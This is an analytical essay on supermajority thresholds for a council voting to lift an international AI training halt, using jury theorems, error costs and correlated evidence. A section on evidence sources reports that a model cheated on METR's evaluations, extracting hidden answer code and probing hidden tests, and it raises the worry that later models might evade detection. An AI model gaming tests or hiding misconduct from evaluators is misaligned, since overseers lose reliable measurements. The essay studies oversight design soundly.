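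Other critics doubt that supermajority rules protect the right people. Anthony McGann, in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004), argues that they protect only minorities that favour the status quo. Under simple majority, a losing minority can win over part of the majority and reverse the decision later, though this doesn't help if the decision has already caused a catastrophe. Melissa Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many* (2013), objects that supermajority rules give unequal weight to people's judgments and often favour groups that are already powerful. A threshold of twelve lets any four council members block a vote to end the halt. These could be four poor countries that would share the danger but none of the profit, or four rich ones whose companies sell the only approved models.

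Defenders of supermajorities reply that a bias is justified when one mistake is worse than the other. Criminal courts make it hard to convict because most people think it worse to punish the innocent than to free the guilty. Civil courts have no such reason to favour one side, so they decide on the balance of probabilities. Goodin and List add that defenders of a biased rule must justify the size of the bias as well as its direction. For a halt, the high cost ratio supports a bias against lifting in any single vote. It doesn't show whether the council should require ten votes or fourteen, and a calculation based on one vote is little help in assessing a minority that blocks lifting for thirty years.

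The comparison with a trial also assumes that those who can block a decision have no stake in it. Courts exclude jurors who would profit from an acquittal, but a halt council could not exclude governments that profit from the halt. If four such governments keep voting no after lifting the halt has become safe, the greater harm of lifting it too early no longer justifies their block, because the block isn't protecting anyone from that harm.

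Buchanan and Tullock's argument for consent also doesn't clearly favour keeping the halt. They wanted to protect people from collective decisions that restrict or harm them, and a halt is a collective restriction. A government that wants to resume training could argue that the others need its consent to continue the halt. Its opponents could answer that training that endangers everyone is not a private matter, just as factory smoke is not. That answer is strong only while training is dangerous.

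A council could try to give the power to block a proposal only to the states with the best claim to it, by requiring both a majority of all members and a majority of the members without frontier developers. Four rich governments could then no longer stop a proposal that most of the others supported. But this rule would break May's condition that all voters count equally, and the council would have to decide which states have a frontier developer. Some governments would have a strong interest in that decision, especially those that host a foreign company's data centres or own part of a developer based elsewhere.

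## Calculating a voting threshold from error costs and voter competence

Suppose now that all governments want to lift the halt if lifting is safe and keep it if lifting is dangerous, and that they vote differently only because they read the evidence differently. Voting then pools their judgments, and the best threshold depends on how good those judgments are.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet modeled a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly (the competence, p). Under his jury theorem, if p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 79% of the time with 15 voters and about 93% with 51. If p is below one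 half, larger groups do worse.

*On the significance of the absolute margin* (List, 2004) sets out the assumptions of the classical model. Each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong, and equally good at recognising either truth, so that a government is as likely to support a safe lifting as to oppose a dangerous one. Votes must also be independent, meaning that once we fix whether lifting is safe, one government's vote gives no clue to another's. Governments that rely on the same safety reports would break the independence assumption.

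The theorem can't settle the threshold by itself, because it doesn't account for one mistake being worse than the other. It also gives the probability, before anyone has voted, that a majority will be right, but a council that has just voted eleven to four needs to know how likely it is that lifting the halt is safe given that result.

### From the votes to the threshold

The calculation is easiest in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 that lifting is safe are the same as a probability of 75%. Before the vote, the odds are r/(1 − r), where r is the prior. If lifting is safe, each member votes for it with probability p. If it is dangerous, each member votes for it by mistake with probability 1 − p. A vote in favour is therefore p/(1 − p) times as likely when lifting is safe as when it is dangerous, and by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds by that factor. A vote against divides them by the same factor.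 Each vote against cancels one in favour, which leaves only the margin, m, the votes for lifting minus the votes against:

odds that lifting is safe = r/(1 − r) × (p/(1 − p))^m

Now count one needless voting period of halt as a loss of one unit, so that a premature resumption loses R units. If the council refuses, its expected loss is the probability that lifting is safe. If it lifts the halt, its expected loss is R times the probability that lifting is dangerous. Lifting is the better choice when the odds that it is safe are at least R. Taking logarithms gives the margin that the council should require:

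m ≥ [ln R + ln((1 − r)/r)] / ln(p/(1 − p))

Suppose the council initially leans neither way, so r is 0.5 and the second term in the brackets is zero. If R is 100 and p is 0.7, m must be at least 5.4. When all fifteen members vote, the margin is always an odd number, so the council needs a margin of seven, or eleven votes to four. Ten votes to five would give odds of 69 to 1, below the required 100 to 1, while eleven to four gives 377 to 1. A council of 51 also needs a margin of seven, but can reach it with only 29 votes to 22.

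Weaker judgment makes the requirement much stricter. At p = 0.6, the margin must be at least 11.4, which takes 14 votes out of 15. If R is 1,000 and p is still 0.6, the margin must be just over 17, and even a unanimous council of fifteen falls short, because fifteen votes raise the odds to only 438 to 1. A council of 51 members with the same p could still lift the halt with 35 votes.

The next table shows how often each threshold would lead to each mistake when R = 100, p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, as a check on the first example. The last column is the average loss per vote, in units of one needless voting period.

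| Votes needed, of 15 | Chance that a safe lifting passes | Chance that a dangerous lifting passes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 5% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 87% | 1.5% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.4% | 0.32 |
| 11 | 52% | 0.07% | 0.28 |
| 12 | 30% | 0.01% | 0.36 |
| 15 | 0.5% | almost none | 0.50 |

A threshold of eleven is best, as the formula predicts, though it blocks lifting the halt almost half the time when lifting would be safe. Requiring unanimity is hardly better than never lifting the halt, which would lose half a unit per vote on average.

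The case of p = 0.6 is worse, because with a threshold of 14, a safe lifting would pass only about once in every 190 votes. The formula still gives this threshold because R is calculated as if a mistaken refusal lasted only one period. If votes were annual and a mistaken refusal lasted thirty years on average, R would fall from 100 to about 3, and the threshold from 14 votes to 9. But with a threshold of 9, a safe lifting would pass 61% of the time if members judged afresh each year, so mistaken refusals would be much shorter than thirty years on average. The best threshold for a council that votes repeatedly is probably between 9 and 14.

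### Supermajorities as optimal rules

The derivation so far assumes that the council counts votes and compares the total with a threshold. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, considered any rule that turns yes and no votes into a decision. The rule with the highest expected payoff gives each voter a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), adds one term for the prior and another for the payoffs, and chooses whichever option comes out ahead. If all voters are equally competent, the weights are equal and the rule is a supermajority, or a simple majority if the prior and payoff terms cancel out. In *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984), they reached a similar result for a group that cares only about being right and starts with a bias towards the status quo.

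When one mistake is much worse than the other and the members are equally good judges, no other way of combining their votes does better than a supermajority rule, so a supermajority need not be a compromise between majority rule and unanimity.

Nitzan and Paroush show in a corollary that if the prior and the payoffs outweigh all the voters' weights combined, no pattern of votes should change the decision, and the decision-maker may as well not consult anyone. A council in that situation should keep the halt even if all fifteen members vote to end it, until it has better evidence or better judges.

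The required odds can also serve as a standard of proof. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 99%. Goodin and List put the standard in a criminal trial at something like 95%. That would be right if convicting an innocent person were 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. With R = 19, r = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the halt council would need ten votes, exactly two-thirds.

If a council applied the same high standard to the claim that lifting is dangerous, it would have to accept inconclusive results. Goodin and List consider this acceptable for a drug with mild effects. The state approves the drug if it is 90% certain that it works, bans it if it is 90% certain that it does more harm than good, and otherwise allows its sale as a folk remedy without endorsing it. A halt council could similarly treat a margin of seven votes in either direction as proof and anything smaller as a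 reason to do more research. The cap would stay in force after an inconclusive vote, but nobody could cite the result as a finding that lifting was dangerous.

### Margins and fractions

List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. If the jurors are equally competent in both cases, the second verdict is more likely to be correct, although the first looks far more convincing, because the second jury's margin is fourteen votes and the first's is only twelve. Once we know the margin, the size of the group and the proportion in favour make no difference. Condorcet seems to have understood this, since in most of his later work he described majorities by a number of votes rather than a fraction.

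A two-thirds rule therefore requires stronger evidence in a larger council. A vote of 10 out of 15 is a margin of 5, and 34 out of 51 is a margin of 17. At p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the smaller council would lift the halt at odds of about 8 to 1 that lifting was safe, and the larger one would need odds of 985 to 1. If states expanded the council from 15 to 51 members and kept the two-thirds rule, they would make the standard of proof about 130 times as strict, probably without meaning to.

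Seen this way, the two draft agreements require equally little evidence, because a margin of two can be enough under both: two votes to none in the MIRI agreement's initial council, and six to four under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft. At p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, that makes the odds about 5.4 to 1. For a margin of two to be enough at R = 100, each member would have to be right 91% of the time. The second draft's worst case, a single vote in favour with nine abstentions, has a margin of one, the same as eight votes to seven. (The formula treats an abstention as no evidence at all, though a government that abstains may well have doubts.)

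A treaty could state the threshold as a margin instead. If lifting the halt required seven more votes for than against, a full council of fifteen would need a vote of eleven to four. With four members absent, nine to two would be enough. The same margin would still work if the membership changed, as long as new members were as competent as the old ones.

A threshold set as a fraction of the votes can also fail in large councils. Fey (2003), in *A note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with supermajority voting rules*, proves that in a large enough group, the jury theorem still holds under a supermajority rule if the voters' average competence is higher than the fraction of votes required. If average competence is lower than that fraction, the chance that the group chooses correctly falls towards zero as the group grows. Suppose lifting the halt is safe and each government is right 60% of the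 time. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal to lift it passes 40% of the time in a council of 15, about 20% in a council of 51 and about 3% in a conference of 193, the number of UN member states. If the rule instead required a margin of thirteen votes, as the formula does for R = 100, the figures would be 0.5%, about 40% and about 97%.

Fey counts a failure to decide as no better than a wrong decision. That is too harsh for a single vote on a halt, where refusing to resume does much less damage than resuming too early. But his result is still alarming for lock-in, because a conference of nearly two hundred governments with a two-thirds rule might keep the halt in place for decades even though most of its members correctly voted to end it every year.

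List accepts that a group may have other reasons to require a certain fraction of the votes, such as protecting minorities or making its decisions legitimate. These reasons concern consent, as Buchanan and Tullock's do, and would apply even if every member had perfect judgment.

### When voters recognise danger better than safety

The margin is all that matters only if voters are equally good at recognising safety and danger, and some would not be. A cautious government might oppose almost every dangerous proposal but also many safe ones, while an optimistic government might support almost every safe proposal but also many dangerous ones. Tests can be uneven in the same way. *Is Diversity in Capabilities Desirable When Adding Decision Makers?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2016) gives the example of the PSA test for prostate cancer, which is better at identifying men who have the disease than at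 clearing those who don't. If most council members relied on a safety test with a similar flaw, their votes would share it.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan derived the best rule for such voters in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997). A vote for lifting and a vote against it no longer cancel out. Suppose each member opposes a dangerous lifting 90% of the time but supports a safe one only 60% of the time. A vote in favour is then six times as likely if lifting is safe (60% versus 10%), so it multiplies the odds that lifting is safe by six. A vote against is only 2.25 times as likely if lifting is dangerous (90% versus 40%), so it divides those odds by 2.25. If the members are optimists who support a safe lifting 90% of the time and oppose a dangerous one 60% of the time, a vote in favour multiplies the odds by 2.25 and a vote against divides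 them by six.

The table applies these factors to a council with R = 100 and r = 0.5. Average competence is 75% in every row.

| Members' judgment | Votes needed, of 15 | Votes needed, of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 10 | 28 |
| Better at recognising danger | 7 | 18 |
| Better at recognising safety | 13 | 37 |

A council of fifteen cautious members should lift the halt on a minority vote, even though premature resumption is a hundred times as bad as a needless period of halt. If lifting were dangerous, only one or two members would be expected to support it, so seven votes in favour would be strong evidence that it is safe. By the same reasoning, a majority among optimists can be evidence of danger. In a council of 51 optimists, about 46 would support a safe lifting and about 20 a dangerous one. A vote of 29 to 22 in favour is closer to the second figure, so it is strong evidence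 of danger.

List proves the general result that a fixed margin in favour of lifting becomes more convincing as the council grows if voters are better at recognising danger than safety, and less convincing if they are better at recognising safety. When these abilities differ, neither a fixed margin nor a fixed fraction suits councils of every size.

States choosing the council's members could try to avoid this problem. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan study simple majority voting when two possible answers are equally likely to be right beforehand. They find that adding two members who are both better at recognising when the same answer is right helps less than adding two with balanced judgment and the same average competence. Adding two with opposite strengths helps most. This suggests that a cautious government and an optimistic one would make a better pair than two of either kind, although the result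 does not cover supermajorities.

### What equal votes leave out

Members also differ in overall competence, so giving each of them one vote wastes information. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) considers five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best two alone. If the group follows the best two when they agree and a majority of the other three when they don't, it is right 92.7% of the time. The formula for weights gives a voter who is right 90% of the time more than five times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time.

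Governments are unlikely to agree to rank one another's judgment in a treaty, so equal votes are the more realistic case. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) show in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* that if all members share the same goal, the best threshold for equal votes is the same whether they vote for what they believe or adjust their votes to improve the group's decision.

A yes or no vote also does not record how sure the voter is. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, point out that someone 99% sure and someone 51% sure cast identical votes. If each government reported a probability instead, the council could multiply the odds together. Starting from an even prior, one independent member who is 99% sure would bring the odds to 99 to 1, whereas eleven who are each 51% sure would bring them to only about 1.6 to 1. Ben-Yashar and Danziger prove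 that voting makes full use of what members know only if each member's evidence can take no more than two strengths. Their alternative works when everyone has the same goal, because nobody then gains by exaggerating. On a real council, a government with an interest in the outcome could claim to be 99.9% sure, and that one report could outweigh most of the others. An ordinary vote limits how much one member can distort the result.

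### When R, r or p is in dispute

All three of the formula's inputs are open to dispute, but some affect the result more than others. The table shows the votes needed in a council of fifteen if the prior is 0.5 and members are equally good at recognising safety and danger.

| R | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 40 | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| 500 | more than 15 | 12 | 10 |
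| 1,000 | more than 15 | 12 | 10 |

If members are competent, even large disagreements about R change the threshold only modestly, because the formula uses R's logarithm. At p = 0.7, doubling R adds less than half a vote before rounding. Estimates of R from Bostrom's and Jones's models run from about 40 to about 900, which moves the threshold only from ten votes to twelve. At p = 0.6, the same range moves it from thirteen votes to more than the council has.

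The threshold depends on R and the prior r only through R multiplied by the odds that lifting is dangerous. With R = 100 and p = 0.7, the threshold is twelve votes if r is 0.1, eleven if it is 0.5 and nine if it is 0.9. A simple majority is enough once r reaches about 0.98. A government that thinks R is 1,000 and r is 0.9 would choose the same threshold as one that thinks R is 100 and r is 0.5, so governments can agree on the rule while disagreeing about both the stakes and the danger. States could raise r by allowing a vote only after a proposal had passed demanding technical tests. They would then have to be careful that members did not count the same tests again as fresh evidence when they voted.

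Competence has the largest effect and is the hardest input to measure. With R = 100 and r = 0.5, eight votes out of fifteen would be enough only if each member were right 99% of the time, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough if p were below about 58%. Shapley and Grofman suggest estimating competence from a person's record of predictions or from other experts' ratings, but no government has a record of judging when to lift an AI halt. The council could score members' forecasts on smaller questions, such as whether a new model will fail a safety test, but success at these might be weak evidence that a member can judge when to lift the halt.

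Overestimating competence is also more harmful than underestimating it. Suppose the council sets the threshold at eleven because it believes that p is 0.7. If p is really 0.6, a vote of eleven to four means odds of only 17 to 1 that lifting is safe, and a dangerous lifting is about fourteen times as likely to pass as the council expected. On average, the council loses 0.36 units more each time it votes than it would with the best threshold for p = 0.6. If p is really 0.8, the threshold is only one vote too high, and the average extra loss is 0.05 units.

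## Shared evidence and national interest as limits on what votes can show

The threshold formula assumes that members judge independently and all want the same thing. Both assumptions would probably be false for a halt council, because its members would learn about the danger from the same few sources, and some might vote the same way regardless of what they learned.

### Correlated votes

The correlation between two members' votes, ρ, measures how strongly they tend to be right or wrong together, given whether lifting the halt is safe. It is 0 if they judge independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved that a majority can still be reliable when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation is low. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state his theorem as a guarantee that a majority is right with probability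 at least d²/(d² + σ²), where d is the expected number of correct votes minus half the total, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes.

Positive correlation increases the variance and so weakens the guarantee. If 15 voters are each right 70% of the time, d is 3, and the guarantee is 74% when they are independent but only 26% when ρ is 0.5. These are minimums, and the actual probability can be much higher, as it is for the independent voters, at 95%.

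A common statistical adjustment gives a rougher but more intuitive measure. The average of n votes with pairwise correlation ρ varies as much as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. For 15 votes with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 15/8, so the council's votes carry about as much information as two independent votes. Adding members would hardly help, because the number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. The votes of a 193-state conference with the same correlation would still be equivalent to only about two independent votes.

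The adjustment leaves out where the correlation comes from, which can matter more than its size. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) models voters who each follow an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise rely on their own judgment. The leader has no vote and is as likely to be right as anyone else. Karge shows that ρ then equals π², so a correlation of 0.5 means each voter follows the leader about 71% of the time. A respected testing organisation could easily have that much influence over a council.

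Suppose such a council, with p = 0.7 and an even prior, votes eleven to four for lifting the halt. If members voted independently, the odds would be 377 to 1 that lifting is safe. In Karge's model, the odds are almost 3 to 1 that it is not safe, so the vote is evidence of danger. This is because about 14 members would probably agree with a leader who correctly called lifting safe, but only about 12 with a leader who was wrong, and eleven votes are closer to the second case. A unanimous vote would put the odds at 18 to 1 in favour of safety. No adjustment that only reduces the number of voters could produce both results.

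Even a weak correlation can make a large group's majority less reliable. When p is 0.7, Karge's condition for the majority in a large group to be almost certainly right is that ρ is below about 0.08. Above that, the majority in a very large council would follow the leader and be right 70% of the time, no more often than one member alone. Kaniovski (2008) finds, in a different model, that adding jurors whose votes are positively correlated can make a jury worse until it reaches a certain size.

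Correlation also weakens the protection that unanimity seems to offer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes simulations of panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between the random variables that determine their answers (the answers themselves are less correlated), all 14 are wrong in 1.5% of cases. That is about twenty times the chance that a council of fifteen independent members would lift the halt with eleven votes when doing so is dangerous.

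### When everyone sees the same evidence

Correlation of this kind only makes a group less reliable than its size suggests, whereas shared evidence can limit what a group of any size can establish. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), Dietrich and List give the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror may read the evidence sensibly and still convict. A halt council would be in the same position if a dangerous model behaved well in every available test.

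In Condorcet's model, votes depend directly on the truth, whereas in Dietrich and List's they depend on it only through the evidence that members share. Members judge independently once the evidence is fixed, and their competence is the probability that they read it as an ideal observer would. That observer draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence but can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer, so its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and can't go higher.

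In an earlier version of the paper, Dietrich and List (2002) explain that the model still applies if each member sees only part of a common pool of evidence. It also applies if members deliberate before they vote, since what they say to one another can count as part of the evidence.

In the model, the shared evidence also limits how much a vote can prove. A vote to lift the halt, even a unanimous one in a jury of ten million, can multiply the odds that lifting is safe by at most the likelihood ratio of the evidence. This is the chance that the evidence would point to safety if lifting were safe, divided by the chance that it would do so if lifting were dangerous. If the evidence is misleading 5% of the time in either case, the ratio is 95/5, or 19. A council that considers wrongly lifting the halt 100 times as bad as wrongly keeping it needs odds of 100 to 1. If it starts from even odds,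 a vote based on this evidence can raise them to at most 19 to 1, so it could never justify lifting the halt.

The table gives the odds, to 1, that lifting the halt is safe after different votes. These odds are calculated assuming that members read the evidence correctly 70% of the time and that the prior odds are even.

| Votes for lifting, of 15 | Independent votes | Evidence misleading 5% of the time | Evidence misleading 0.5% of the time |
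|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 69 | 15 | 51 |
| 11 | 377 | 18 | 130 |
| 12 | 2,050 | 19 | 181 |
| 15 | about 330,000 | 19 | 199 |

The statistical adjustment would account for almost none of this problem. In the third column, the correlation between two members' votes is only about 0.035, so fifteen votes are worth about ten independent ones. Ten independent votes in favour would give odds of well over 1,000 to 1, but here even fifteen cannot raise the odds above 19 to 1.

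A higher threshold does not solve the problem either. If the evidence is misleading 5% of the time, a dangerous proposal to lift the halt would get eleven votes 2.6% of the time, about forty times as often as the council would expect if it assumed the votes were independent. The average loss per vote would be 1.6 units, compared with 0.5 if the council never lifted the halt. Requiring unanimity would reduce the loss to 0.51, but only because almost nothing would pass. No threshold would do better than leaving the halt in place until there was better evidence. If the evidence is misleading only 0.5% of the time, however, eleven votes are still enough.

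Voting again on the same evidence can make both mistakes worse. Suppose members assess an unchanged body of evidence afresh each year. If the evidence wrongly pointed to safety, a proposal to lift the halt would have about an even chance of getting eleven votes each year and would probably pass within a few years. If the evidence wrongly pointed to danger when lifting the halt was safe, the proposal would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing each year. A council could then keep an unnecessary halt for decades, with each vote seeming to confirm the last.

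### Who would produce the evidence

Few organisations can test the most advanced AI systems, and they depend on developers for access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

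METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, while counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative tasks had no data left. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

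Governments could read this result very differently. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and below Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. In a council deciding whether to allow training beyond such a model, some members might rely on the lowest estimate and others on the highest. Voting could average out their differences in interpretation, but it couldn't fix a test that a model can cheat on or supply the missing data on the longest tasks.

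METR nevertheless concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, placed the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A government that read both documents would have two reassuring assessments, but they would not be independent.

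OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It cautions readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Better behaviour in future tests could also be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious misconduct. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. If it had, fifteen governments could all make the same mistake of treating a clean test report as good news.

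An international halt might concentrate the evidence in even fewer sources. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the council's members would probably all start from the technical case in the Director-General's proposal. States with strong research institutes could check it, but others might have little choice but to trust it.

### Separate evaluations

States can fund several evaluations to reduce their reliance on shared evidence. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that with a suitable voting rule, a large group can still reach the right answer if the average covariance between its voters becomes small as the group grows. Adding members to a halt council is therefore no substitute for adding sources of evidence. If a 15-member council splits evenly among three independent evaluators, with each member following one of them, the average correlation is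 about 0.29, and the statistical adjustment makes the council equivalent to three independent voters. A council of 150 split the same way would still be equivalent to about three.

Three good evaluations could be enough to justify ending the halt. Suppose the odds of safety start out even and each evaluation has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. If all three indicate safety, the odds rise to about 6,900 to 1. If two indicate safety and one indicates danger, the odds are only 19 to 1, so a council that needs odds of 100 to 1 should wait.

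But these odds are very sensitive to a flaw the evaluators share. If there is a 1% chance that the same kind of model can fool all three evaluators' tests, so that they report safety whatever the truth, the odds after three favourable reports fall from about 6,900:1 to about 85:1, below what the council needs. To avoid that, the evaluators would have to use different methods and staff, and get access that the developers can't shape or withdraw.

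Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. Governments' mistakes would be more independent if they read different reports, but each government would know less. A halt council could avoid much of this tension by keeping the evaluators apart until they had finished their reports, then giving every member all of them. The members' votes would still be correlated, but the evaluators they relied on would be much harder to fool as a group.

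### Votes that would be the same whatever the evidence

Better evidence helps only if members respond to it. Jury theorems usually assume that voters share a common purpose. Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, describes the variant that allows for conflicting interests as the politically relevant one. A state with the leading AI developers might vote to lift the halt so that it can exploit its lead, and a state that is behind might vote to keep the halt to prevent that.

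If a state would be as likely to support ending the halt when that is dangerous as when it is safe, its vote gives no evidence about safety. The same is true of a state that would always oppose ending the halt.

In the earlier example of an eleven-to-four vote, members are independent, p = 0.7 and the prior is even. If three of the eleven supporters and one of the four opponents would have voted the same way whatever the evidence, the informative votes are eight to three. The margin falls from seven to five and the odds fall from 377:1 to 69:1, which is not enough for a cost ratio of 100. Excluding uninformative votes can also favour lifting the halt. A vote of nine to six has a margin of only three, but if four of the six opponents would have opposed any proposal, the informative votes are nine to two and the odds are again 377:1.

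The right threshold therefore depends on how many votes are fixed and in which direction. The table assumes that the cost ratio is 100 and that everyone knows which votes are fixed.

| Fixed votes, of 15 | Best threshold | Chance that a safe lifting passes | Chance that a dangerous lifting passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 52% | 0.07% |
| Four for lifting | 13 | 31% | 0.06% |
| Four against lifting | 9 | 31% | 0.06% |
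| Four on each side | 11 | 8% | 0.02% |

Raising the threshold is a good remedy for fixed votes in favour of lifting the halt, but not for fixed votes against. If the council kept a threshold of eleven with four fixed votes in favour, it would approve a dangerous lifting 2.2% of the time, about thirty times as often as it intended. With four fixed votes against and the same threshold, every other member would have to vote for lifting, which would happen only 2% of the time when lifting was safe. At a threshold of twelve, lifting could never pass. With four fixed votes on each side, the threshold doesn't need to change, but only seven members' votes provide any information, and changing the threshold can't replace the information lost from the other eight.

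In practice, nobody would know for certain which votes were fixed by national interest, or even in which direction, since a state with leading developers might profit from either ending the halt or keeping it. A government that votes no ten years in a row could be protecting an interest, or it could have been right every time.

### Votes against interest

Even so, a known interest can make some votes more useful. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a state with much to gain from lifting the halt will support lifting regardless, and that otherwise it votes honestly and judges correctly with probability p = 0.7. A vote in favour then raises the odds of safety by a factor of only 1.3. A vote against lowers them by a factor of 2.3, as much as it would from a state with no interest, because this state would oppose lifting only if it had judged honestly. For a state that gains from the halt, a vote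 to end it is more informative than a vote to keep it.

An eleven-to-four vote can therefore mean quite different things, though an ordinary threshold treats every such vote the same. If six of the eleven supporters are states of the first kind and the other nine members have no stake, the odds are about 12 to 1. If those six are instead as likely to be set on keeping the halt as states of the first kind are to be set on ending it, the odds are 377 to 1.

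Not every biased government ignores the evidence. Some lean towards one option but would change their vote if the evidence were strong enough, and a vote against their leaning can then be especially informative. Kattwinkel and Winter (2024), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, study how to design a decision when the members of a group are known to favour one side. They allow for any kind of procedure and find that the best one is still a vote. (Members may also depart from their own evidence because of how they expect others to vote, which depends on the rule.)

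A council would have trouble using this in practice. Governments would argue over who had an interest, and a treaty that gave more weight to votes against interest would encourage them to disguise theirs. A vote that looks like a sacrifice may also have been bought, for example by a rich government offering cheap access to its models.

Such pressure could even make a unanimous vote less convincing than a divided one. *When consensus acquits* considers a court whose judges may defer to a dominant member or take orders from a power that wants a conviction. Judges who do so convict unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty, so a unanimous verdict may be a sign that someone has compromised the court.

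Suppose there is a 1% chance that a powerful state has secured every vote on a halt council of fifteen. If lifting the halt were safe, honest, independent members who are each right 70% of the time (p = 0.7) would all vote for it less than 0.5% of the time, so a unanimous vote would more probably come from pressure than from agreement. The odds that lifting is safe would be only about 1.5 to 1 after a unanimous vote, compared with 377 to 1 after a vote of eleven to four, because dissent would show that the state had not secured every vote. If the members shared good evidence and read it well, honest unanimity would be more common and the gap between these odds would shrink. But a council that required unanimity to guard against this pressure would accept only the result that the pressure is most likely to produce.

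## How a voting rule changes the way states vote

A voting rule can make it sensible for a government to vote against its own evidence, even if nobody has pressured it and it has no interest to protect. A government's vote changes the result only when the other votes leave the proposal exactly one short of the threshold, which makes that government the pivotal voter. A government that wants its vote to do good should therefore ask what would probably be true if it were pivotal.

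Suppose a council of fifteen must agree unanimously to lift the halt, its members all want the same thing, and each is right 70% of the time. One government's experts conclude that lifting the halt is dangerous. Its vote matters only if the other fourteen vote to lift. If those fourteen vote honestly, then fourteen assessments favor lifting and one opposes it, so starting from even odds, the odds that lifting is safe are about 61,000 to 1. Even if wrongly lifting the halt is 100 times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the government should vote to lift. But the other fourteen can reason the same way, and if several of them set their own evidence aside, a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

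### Convicting the innocent

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out the consequences of this reasoning in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In their model, each juror privately sees one piece of evidence, which is equally likely to be right whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The jurors agree on how bad each kind of wrong verdict would be. They vote once, simultaneously and without talking to each other, and the defendant goes free unless enough of them vote to convict. For a halt, voting to convict corresponds to voting to lift the halt, and an innocent defendant corresponds to a halt that would be dangerous to lift.

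Honest voting under unanimity is usually not an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of voting in which nobody could do better by changing their own vote. In the equilibrium that Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe, members who see safety always vote to lift, and members who see danger vote to lift with probability s. The value of s has to leave a pivotal member who sees danger indifferent between the two votes. With an even prior and n members, that requires:

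[(p + (1 − p)s) / ((1 − p) + ps)]^(n − 1) × (1 − p)/p = R

The fraction in square brackets is the chance that a member votes to lift when lifting is safe, divided by the chance that it does so when lifting is dangerous. As s rises, the fraction falls towards 1 and each vote to lift becomes weaker evidence. The table applies the formula to a council of fifteen with p = 0.7 and compares unanimity with the best threshold for each cost ratio.

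| R | Rule | Chance that a member who sees danger votes to lift | Chance that a safe lifting passes | Chance that a dangerous lifting passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unanimity | 86% | 52% | 21% |
| 1 | 8 votes | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | Unanimity | 56% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 9 votes | 0% | 87% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Unanimity | 35% | 4% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 11 votes | 0% | 52% | 0.07% |

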